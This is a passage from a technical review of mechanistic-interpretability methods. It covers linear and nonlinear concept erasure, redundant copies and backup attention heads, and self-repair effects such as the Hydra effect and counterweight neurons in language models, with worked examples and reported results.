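Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a condition that makes the repeated rounds unnecessary. They proved that every class has the same average vector exactly when no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is a convex function of the probe's output, such as squared error or cross-entropy.

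For a convex loss, a probe's average loss over a class is at least as large as its loss at the class's average vector. Replacing every input with its class average therefore cannot increase the probe's total loss. If the class averages are equal, the probe gives the same output for every replaced input, so on the original inputs it can do no better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, adding a small weight in a suitable direction lowers the cross-entropy loss below that of the best constant guess.

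LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. The edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. The matrix W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the rescaled vector that lies along the differences between class averages, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE is therefore a form of mean replacement that sets the vector to its overall mean along the directions that separate the classes and keeps everything else. If the vectors have zero mean and vary equally in all directions, LEACE deletes the part of the vector along the difference between class averages. *MidSteer* (2026) describes this special case.

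With two classes, the LEACE formula estimates the strength of the class signal with the best linear predictor, then subtracts that amount along the difference between the class averages. For the noisy copies, this reduces (1, 1) to (0, 0). Deleting the probe's own direction instead leaves about (0.88, −0.10), so most of the first copy survives.

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech labels. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common label. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The methods also differed in where the model seemed to use the information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 after subtracting the damage from random deletions,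 which suggests that the peak at layer 6 came mostly from deleting other information.

LEACE changes each vector so little that Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer, which they call *concept scrubbing*. Removing parts of speech raised the prediction loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The researchers call this strong evidence that language models rely on part-of-speech information. The random control may be too mild, though, because deleting random directions usually changes the vector less. In the largest Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting with word frequencies alone. Losing information about context should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the damage must have come from disturbing the vectors.

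### What nonlinear readers can still recover

Making the class averages equal prevents only linear probes from recovering the class. Suppose a vector holds (r, rc), where r is +1 or −1 at random and c is the class. Both numbers average 0 in each class, so LEACE leaves the vector unchanged. But multiplying the two numbers gives c, and an MLP layer can approximate a product. INLP and methods based on the difference between class averages also miss a copy in this form.

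In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about an attribute survives erasure in practice. They used vectors that four image models had produced from photographs of faces, and tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, they removed one attribute with LEACE and then trained new probes to recover it. The scores below, averaged for each model, give the probability that a probe ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance.

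| Probe after LEACE | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear, on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new images | 0.863–0.903 |

The exact 0.5 follows from the theorem, so it is not evidence that the removal worked on other images. The class averages are equal only in the data used to compute them and differ slightly in new images. The neural network's scores are a more serious problem because the model's later layers are also nonlinear and might recover the attribute too. However, a network trained to find the attribute may find it in a form that the original model never uses.

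He and colleagues also found that removing one property can damage another. In a set of chest X-rays, 88% of the patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. If a collapsed lung raises some number in the vector by 1, the average is 0.77 higher for patients with tubes. An eraser that preserves this effect of a collapsed lung can make the averages equal only by putting patients with tubes 0.77 below other patients with the same diagnosis. This makes collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients with tubes, and the number still differs between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis. After LEACE, a linear probe's score for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Removing the tube information separately within each diagnosis kept the score at 0.865, and probes could recover the tube about equally well after either method. In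 a substitution test, a fall in performance after LEACE could therefore come from damage to a correlated property. Balancing the labels, as with class prototypes, avoids this particular problem.

Methods for hiding a property from nonlinear readers have improved, but none guarantees complete removal in practice. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) showed in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that a nonlinear classifier could partly recover properties that earlier nonlinear methods were meant to remove. Their method trains a series of encoders, each of which reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the vector and the property. This measure is zero only when the two are independent.

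In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce a vector z that is independent of the property c, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from z and c. If the decoder rebuilds the vector perfectly and z is independent of c, z has lost only the property. They tested this on short biographies, with gender as the property to remove. When new classifiers could predict gender from BERT's vectors with only about 56% accuracy, close to chance, they could still predict the person's profession with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of removal, profession accuracy with Akbari and colleagues' method was 56% or 61%, depending on whether the method could use profession labels.

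The proof assumes that the property is independent of everything else worth keeping. Gender and profession are not independent in these biographies, so no method can remove all information about gender and keep all information about profession. The results also varied between models. With vectors from a LLaMA model, classifiers still guessed gender with about 63% accuracy.

Later layers take the original kind of vector as input, not the encoder's, so the decoder rebuilds a vector of the original kind for a different value of the property. Simai and colleagues used the difference between two such rebuilt vectors to make a language model's text less toxic. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074. With an edit based on class averages that kept the text about equally on topic, the score was 0.095. Using the rebuilt vectors is a nonlinear counterpart to adding the difference between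 prototypes, and it could in principle change copies that an edit based on averages leaves intact.

### How much of the vector to replace

Replacing more directions misses fewer copies but disturbs more unrelated content. When Elazar and colleagues deleted random directions from BERT, its accuracy fell by 0.25 percentage points with 36 directions deleted, 4.5 with 264, and 82 with 738. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), the removed property became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions.

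Two edits can also remove the same linear information but damage the model by very different amounts. In the LLaMA 7B experiment, an older method that ignores correlations between the vector's numbers raised the loss to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues note that they would have overestimated the model's reliance on parts of speech if they had used only the older method.

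Stronger edits to the same vector can also lower the model's performance. On the small set of sentences that Tucker and colleagues used to choose their settings, the question-answering model scored 75.8 after a mild edit and 67.2 after the strongest one, using probes with 30% of their inputs masked. They suspect that strong edits produce vectors unlike any the model normally computes.

Reducing a signal without deleting it avoids much of this disturbance, but it makes probes a poor check on the edit. If an edit halves a number, a new probe can double its weight on that number. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports that new linear probes did exactly as well after such an edit as before. But the network's own weights are fixed, so the same edit can still change its output.

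The width of the replacement therefore affects what a changed or unchanged output shows. If a narrow edit changes the output and a control of the same size does not, the network very probably uses the information, even if other copies remain. If the narrow edit changes nothing, the network may be using another copy. An unchanged output after replacing the whole vector shows that the network needs no input-specific information from it on those inputs, whether linear or nonlinear, but a changed output could come from anything the vector held. A researcher can start with an edit based on the difference between class averages, or with LEACE, and widen it only if the output stays the same, repeating the control at each width.

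## Copies spread over several components or positions

Replacing a whole vector removes every copy of a piece of information inside it, but a different component or token position may hold another copy. The network can then use that copy to give its usual answer, even when it normally uses the replaced vector too.

### Two copies and an OR

Suppose c is 1 or 0 with equal probability, components p and q both carry it, and the network outputs max(p, q).

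| Replacement | Output when c = 1 | Output when c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| p or q set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p set to its mean, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| p set to 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR network described earlier, when c = 1, replacing either component alone with 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing both changes it to 0.

The result also depends on the input's class. The average of p is 1 when c = 1 and 0 when c = 0. Replacing p with the other class's average therefore changes the output when c = 0 but not when c = 1. Testing both classes can reveal a dependence that testing only one would miss.

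Let d(K) be the fall in the output when an experimenter replaces all the components in a set K. The *interaction* between p and q is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I(p, q) = d(p, q) − d(p) − d(q)

With c = 1 and zeros as replacements, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. It would be 0 if the network computed p + q, and −1 if it computed min(p, q), which needs both components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' interaction, described earlier, has the opposite sign.

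The network may also contain a component r that later layers don't use. Replacing only q or only r has no effect, so testing components one at a time doesn't distinguish the backup q from the irrelevant r. If p has already been replaced, replacing q lowers the output by 1, but replacing r still has no effect.

The choice of score can create a false interaction. Suppose two components each add 2 to a logit difference of 3. Replacing either one leaves a difference of 1 and the right answer, but replacing both leaves −1 and the wrong answer. The components look like an OR when scored by accuracy, since either one is enough for the right answer, but their contributions to the logit difference add with no interaction.

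### Name-mover heads and their backups

Wang and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. When the model completes the sentence about Mary and John, three heads in the last layers attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To check that these *name-mover heads* copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

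Replacing the outputs of all three heads with their means over sentences containing three different names reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads contribute more to the right answer than any others. Changes in other heads' contributions made up for most of the loss, an effect known as *self-repair*.

After the replacement, Wang and colleagues measured every head's direct contribution again and selected eight *backup name-mover heads*. Only four of these behave much like the original name movers. Of the rest, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". The group's boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since Wang and colleagues included heads with an effect above 2% that did not already belong to another group.

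Backups can also escape the circuit tests described earlier. If a model runs two identical circuits and combines them with an OR, either circuit passes such a test alone. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of *completeness*. They remove the same set K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compare the average logit differences F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

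A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads from both, the full model did much better than the circuit.

Testing every possible K is impractical, because even a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Testing random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed no large gap for the circuit that included the eight backups. A greedy search, which built up K one component at a time to widen the gap, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore still missing something important.

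### Measuring a component after removing others

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, presents a way to find backups automatically. The researcher supplies a *primary set* S, such as the three name movers, and the method measures how much each remaining component's effect grows when S is removed. Let z be the model's ordinary logits and z with a subscript the logits after removing the components listed. The score for a candidate u is

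growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z − z_u)

The first term is the size of u's effect with S removed, and the second is its size with S present. E measures size as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's ordinary probabilities and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore counts as no change, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same.

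In the OR example with c = 1 and p as the primary set, q has positive growth and r has none. A component that matters equally with and without S also scores zero, because the method measures how much more important a component becomes without S, not how important it already is.

The study proves two propositions. The first says that some backups are undetectable from measurements of single components in the intact model. The proof uses a network like this one:

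score = s + (1 − s)b

The primary set supplies s, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 after removal, and the backup supplies b = 1. While s is 1, the network multiplies b by 0, so removing b or making a small change to it doesn't affect the score. A component that the network always ignores would give the same measurements if it had the same activation. When s is 0, removing b lowers the score from 1 to 0, but removing the ignored component still has no effect.

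The second proposition concerns interactions among more than two components. A three-way interaction is the part of a joint effect that remains after subtracting the single effects and the pairwise interactions, and larger interactions are defined the same way. Removing S changes u's effect by the sum of all interactions between u and one or more members of S. With three primary heads, there are seven such interactions: three with one primary head, three with two, and one with all three. The method measures only their sum, in which interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

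### How much the backups hide

The study's main experiments set the outputs of attention heads to zero. On its version of the Mary and John task, the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57. The table compares the sum of the drops in logit difference from removing each head separately with the drop from removing the whole group.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate falls | Joint fall |
|---|---|---|
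| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, whereas for a random set of the same size the joint damage roughly equaled that sum. Treating the name movers and the backups as two units gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half the joint damage.

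The heads' direct contributions to the logit difference changed far more than the logit difference itself.

| Heads | Contribution before | Contribution after removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, so the eight backups account for only about half of the compensation. Wang and colleagues had noticed part of the rest. After the replacement, the heads that normally contribute against the right name did so less, and one began to contribute in its favour.

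To test the method, the study ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set by growth and checked where the eight known backups fell. The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Chance is 0.5. The best standard method for estimating each head's importance in the intact model scored 0.665. Subtracting each head's effect before the removal improved the ranking, since ranking heads only by the size of their effect afterward scored 0.758.

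The AUC was 0.941, but only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. The test also favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. The study therefore made a second set of labels from the intact model, labelling heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little directly. Five heads met these criteria, three of them known backups, and the AUC with these labels was 0.983.

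Backups can sometimes be detected in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers scored 0.93 on the original labels. This is consistent with the first proposition, which covers only measurements of one component at a time, not comparisons between components.

A control shows that the choice of primary set matters, because a general disturbance of the same size does not reveal the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the model's output and depth in the network were chosen. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40.

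The study also tested whether the highest-ranked heads reduce the damage. With the name movers removed, it held the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs so that they could not respond to the removal. Holding them fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads, whose results varied widely.

The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In 12 further tests, the study compared each head's growth with how much of the damage that head repaired. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12.

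### From zeros to averages

Most of these results come from zeroing, which removes a head's constant signal as well as its information about the input. The ranking also holds when heads are replaced with their means, which raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.974. The study computed those means over all positions in the same task's prompts, so they may have kept the signal that a name is repeated.

Backup heads also hide the name movers' importance, whether the replacement is zeros or means. Zeroing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, and replacing them with Wang and colleagues' means lowered it by 5%. As described earlier, Makou and colleagues saw no drop with means.

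The figure of 1.9 may not hold for replacement with means, because the study measured it only with zeros. Removing 11 constant signals at once could disturb later layers more than the single removals suggest, even if no information about the input were lost. Repeating the joint test with means would show how much of the excess comes from losing information that varies between inputs.

When a representation has several copies, replacing only one copy with its average for the other class gives later layers contradictory evidence. The output then depends on how the network combines the copies, as in the OR example. Replacing every suspected copy with its average for that same class avoids the contradiction.

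### Copies at other token positions

Attention can copy information from one token to many later ones. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence or list of words from the single vector that a language model holds at the full stop after it. Across seven language models, this network reproduced simple sentences such as "The captain helped the baker" without error, and typically got more than 85% of lists exactly right. If a researcher replaces the vector at "captain" in a late layer, the vector at the full stop may therefore still encode the word.

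McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to test whether a model uses such copies. They approximated each token's vector as a sum of contributions, one for each word so far. Each contribution depends on the word, its role in the sentence and the role of the token whose vector is being approximated. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "helped" includes a contribution for "spy" as the subject.

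To change "spy" to "astronaut", they subtracted the fitted contribution for "spy" and added the one for "astronaut", both at "spy" and at every later token, in every layer. This resembles adding the difference between two class averages, but the vectors come from a fitted model of the representations rather than from averaging. Across 31 kinds of edit, on tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the network gave the answer for the edited input 90.3% of the time on average.

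McCoy and colleagues then repeated the edits at the target token alone. Changing which word was present worked almost as well as before, but changing a word's role worked much less well. One such edit tried to make "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" describe the economists. They conclude that GPT-OSS keeps a word's identity mostly at that word's own position but spreads information about structure over many positions. A researcher who edited only "polite" could therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not use the word's role.

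Later tokens may hold copies even when an edit at one token succeeds. If the experimenter edits an early layer and lets later positions recompute, attention carries the new word to them and updates the copies. To test the copies separately, the experimenter must hold the later positions at their original values, as in the tests of direct effects described earlier.

A researcher using neutral vectors can first replace the word's own vector with its mean, then extend the replacement to later positions. Replacing every position in a layer is a complete cut, as described earlier. The output is then the same for all inputs of that length, whichever layer the researcher chose, so the test is no longer informative.

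### Choosing what to replace together

If a researcher suspects that certain components hold copies of the representation, the simplest test is to replace them all at once. The group might be heads with similar attention patterns or, as in Kousar and Zia's tests of MambaVision, all blocks of one type. Replacing a whole group also disturbs the network more than replacing one component, so the test needs a control, such as replacing a random group of the same size.

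A sequential search replaces components one after another and leaves each one replaced if the output hardly changes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a search finds only one of two copies. In the OR example, a search that starts with p discards it and then finds that q is essential, while a search that starts with q keeps p. Such a search is acceptable for finding a small circuit that can do the task, but not for listing everything the network uses. Running it in several orders can expose the problem, because the circuits will differ.

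Conditional replacement tests each component after removing a known set. The number of altered runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of candidates, much more slowly than the number of possible groups. The table lists the number of altered runs needed for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, where each run covers all the test prompts.

| Design | Altered runs |
|---|---|
| Each head alone | 144 |
| Every pair | 10,296 |
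| Every set of three | 487,344 |
| Every possible set | about 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Conditional on three known heads | 283 |

On a single GPU, the conditional method took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

The conditional design can still miss copies outside the primary set. Suppose the network computes max(p, q, t) and all three components carry the same bit. With p removed, removing either q or t alone changes nothing because the other still carries the bit. Testing every pair would also find nothing. Backups are easier to find in GPT-2 small because they respond gradually. Using just one of the three name movers as the primary set gave an AUC of 0.94.

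Restoring components, as in the denoising tests described earlier, finds exact copies more easily than replacing them does. If p, q and t all start at 0, restoring any one of them brings the output back to 1, so three tests find all three copies. But restoring one component at a time misses components that work only together, so Chen and colleagues combine replacement with restoration.

They describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of *gate*, and illustrate each with a small network in which x is the sum of two heads' outputs. Both heads output 1, except in the adder, where the second outputs 1.5. The last column gives the interaction, as defined earlier.

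| Gate | Output | Both heads intact | One head set to 0 | Both set to 0 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing one head at a time misses the inputs to an OR gate, and restoring one at a time misses the inputs to an AND gate, but both tests find the inputs to an adder. Chen and colleagues therefore search for important connections with both tests. They label a connection AND if only replacement finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and adder if both do.

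In GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. The three name movers fed the final output through an adder, which fits the finding that zeroing all three together lowers the logit difference by about the sum of the drops from zeroing each alone.

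The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the replacement search keeps many more than the restoration search, some adder connections will appear only in the first and be mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the same number of connections in both searches. They also checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second connection added little damage for AND gates and much more for adders. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect, but this only weakly supports the label because they had chosen those connections partly for that reason.

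## Why other components change when one is replaced

When researchers replace the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, later heads change their contributions and make up for much of the damage. A later component may change because it is a backup that becomes active only when the first one fails, or because it counteracts the first one in every run and has less to counteract after the replacement. Part of the change may also be a side effect of how the network rescales its vectors.

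When a substitution barely changes the output, the interpretation depends on why the other components changed. A backup component can hide the network's use of the replaced component by taking over its role. But if a later component had been cancelling most of its signal, the small change accurately measures the replaced component's net effect on the output.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, 15 times for each prompt, and measured the total effect.

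For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because a replacement can also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the top answer. Late MLP layers also lowered that answer's logit less than before. McGrath and colleagues call the first change the *Hydra effect* and the MLP layers' normal lowering of the logit *erasure*.

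These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The replaced layer's direct effect also predicted well how much the later layers would change. At layer 23 of 32, it accounted for 92% of the variation, and nearly all of the response came from weaker erasure. Attention played a larger part for earlier layers.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might cause self-repair, but self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

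An example shows why it matters whether replacing a component activates a backup or weakens erasure. Suppose a component's output c is normally 1, and the score is c plus the output of a later component. In one network, the later component erases part of c by always outputting −0.7c. In the other, it is a backup that outputs 0.7 if c is 0, and 0 otherwise.

| Run | Score with opponent | Score with backup |
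|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3 | 1 |
| c set to 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| c set to 0, later component frozen | −0.7 | 0 |
| Only the later component set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, component c has a direct effect of 1 on the score, but replacing it lowers the score by only 0.3 because a later component changes in response. In the first network, the later component is an opponent that subtracts 0.7 when c is present and nothing when c is replaced, so c's net contribution was only 0.3. In the second, it is a backup that adds 0.7 only when c is replaced, so c was supplying the whole score. Setting only the later component to 0 distinguishes them, since this raises the score by 0.7 in the first network and has no effect in the second.

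### Rescaling and erasing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In one experiment, each head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, and the analysis covered the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

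Many late heads in several model families showed partial self-repair, though the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the changes in later components exceeded the head's direct effect, so replacing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

One cause they identified is layer normalisation. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes after the head, then

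change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50, even though no later component has changed its output.

The choice of replacement affects the rescaling. For one head in the smallest Pythia model tested, S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of the selected tokens with random swaps, 98.75% with means and 100% with zeros. For another head, followed only by the final normalisation, zeroing sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

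Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because they clipped each token's value to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating the average. They suggest freezing the normalisation factor during a replacement, or at least not using zeros as the replacement.

They also traced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they replaced one head and found, for each selected token, the neuron in the last MLP layer that offset the largest share of the head's lost direct effect. That share was at least 10% on over 40% of the tokens. However, the layer has 11,008 neurons, and many others changed in ways that cancelled out, so picking the largest change on each token exaggerates how much one neuron matters. In the small Pythia model, the neurons involved also varied with the text. No neuron was among the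 ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest.

Attention heads can also erase other components' output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the removal of the name movers to two heads in GPT-2 small that normally lower the correct name's logit. The backup heads use a different mechanism.

### Replacements as doses

Areeb Ahmad, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu propose a more unified explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026). They argue that the components that seem to repair the damage are already responding to the replaced component in normal runs. A single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that changes in proportion to its input, so they varied the size of the replacement.

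Their scale uses matched pairs of prompts from opposite classes, such as a true statement and a false one that differ in a single fact. Let a(x) and a(x′) be a neuron's activations on the two prompts, with midpoint m and difference D:

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

D = a(x′) − a(x)

If a researcher replaces a(x) with v, the *dose* is

dose = 2(m − v) / D

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of 0 moves it to the midpoint, which favours neither class, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation.

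Suppose the activations are 4 on x and −2 on x′. Then m = 1 and D = −6, so replacing the activation on x with zero gives a dose of 2(1 − 0)/(−6) = −1/3. This is past neutral, so the replacement removes the evidence for x's class and adds some for the other class. On x′, D is +6, so replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of +1/3, which leaves some of the original evidence in place.

Mean ablation comes closer to neutral. If the reference set contains both members of every pair, its mean equals the average of the pairs' midpoints, but a single pair's midpoint can be well above or below that average. The table shows three pairs, whose six activations have a mean of 1.

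| Activation on true statement | Activation on false statement | m | D | Dose on true statement from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |

The average dose is 0, but mean ablation is neutral only for the first pair. It is the same as a full swap for the second and changes nothing for the third. Dividing by D also makes the dose large when a pair's activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses from mean ablation as far from neutral as 5.1. Such a dose is not necessarily a large change in the activation, because it is measured relative to each pair's difference.

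The dose varies even more with random swaps. If the other input comes from a balanced set of prompts for the same task, it is equally likely to belong to either class, so the dose tends to be near +1 or near −1. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the apparent noise in self-repair, but they did not test this on the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used.

### Counterweights in four models

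Ahmad and colleagues asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether short factual statements were true or false. For each model, they kept only the pairs of statements that it classified correctly on both counts, which left 478 to 598 pairs. Their score was the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one.

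In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two MLP neurons, called the *core*. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement lowered the score by 53% to 57%.

They then tested 81 units in later parts of the four models. Most were single neurons, and the rest were directions in the output of attention heads or MLP layers. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. They set the core to a given dose, then replaced a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core was set to the same dose. The unit's contribution is how far the score fell after the replacement, so a negative contribution means the unit was lowering the score.

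Between doses of +1 and −1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = b + g × dose

Here b is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and g is its *coupling* to the core. A unit with a negative g is a *counterweight*, because a stronger signal from the core shifts its contribution further against the correct answer. A unit with a positive g is a *relay*.

One Mistral neuron has b = −0.40 and g = −0.40 on true statements. The line predicts a contribution of −0.80 in the normal model and about 0 after a full swap, and the measured values were −0.77 and +0.02. The neuron already pushed against the correct verdict in the normal model. A researcher who only deleted the core would see the neuron's contribution rise, and could wrongly conclude that it had started to support the correct verdict.

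Of the 81 units, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. These 68 units follow the law in the sense that their lines slope, but the criterion doesn't test whether the lines are straight. To check straightness, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the results at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range. A curve with a quadratic term predicted these results better, so the response is smooth but only roughly linear. Below −1, the response flattens.

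Averaging could also make abrupt changes look gradual. If a unit switched on at a different dose for each statement, and those doses were evenly spread, its average contribution over hundreds of statements would follow a straight line. Results for individual statements would show whether this happens. Abrupt switching would not explain why many counterweights already oppose the right verdict in the normal model.

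Two further results suggest that the couplings are a property of the trained models. The main counterweights behaved similarly in versions of the models without instruction tuning. Couplings also tended to be stronger in units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. But alignment predicted a unit's contribution in the normal model about equally well, so the correlation is not evidence specific to the coupling.

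Rescaling explains little of the change in these experiments. Many counterweights switched from opposition to support at stronger doses, which rescaling alone could not cause because it multiplies a unit's direct effect by a positive number. For three prominent counterweights, each in a different model, Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling could account for at most 4.5% of the change, and at most 0.6% at a dose of −1. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which is a share of a head's direct effect. Swapping activations also doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting them usually does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters for deletions.

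### The same test on GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the Mary and John task with 300 pairs of prompts that exchanged the two names. The core was two of the three name-mover heads. Ten other heads in the known circuit come late enough for the swap to affect them. Seven of these followed the linear law, and all seven were counterweights. They included the third name mover and five of the seven heads labelled as backups.

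One of the two heads that normally work against the right name had the strongest coupling, −0.89. A backup head had the next strongest, −0.13, and two other backups had no measurable coupling. The second head that works against the right name had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also swapped the first. The second had therefore been responding to the core largely through the first.

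The count of seven depends somewhat on the method. With another way of choosing the replacement values, all ten heads followed the law. Without the data from the unchanged model, two of the reachable heads no longer met the criterion, and one head met it even though it comes before the core, where the swap cannot affect it.

A head with a negative coupling can still favour the right name in the normal model. For example, a head with b = 1 and g = −0.5 contributes 0.5 in the normal model and 1 when the core is neutral, because a signal from the core normally reduces its contribution. The backup heads, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes as dormant until a researcher removes the name movers, may work this way rather than oppose the right name. Even if the coupling exists before any replacement, as Ahmad and colleagues conclude, the backups can do the name movers' job, so a researcher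 still has to replace both groups together.

Rushing and Nanda had proposed a similar explanation, which they call the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, several heads can perform the same task, and the first to do so leaves a signal that the task is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task. Their evidence is that the backup heads began to copy names when given the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some tasks do not fit the hypothesis, because heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to show self-repair.

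Ahmad and colleagues found that such a signal may travel through the *queries* that later heads compute, which help determine where those heads attend. In the ten reachable heads, couplings were stronger where the query weights aligned more closely with the core's output (rank correlation 0.82). The weights that compute keys or values showed no such pattern. This suggests that the name movers affect later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend.

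### Separating counterweights from dormant backups

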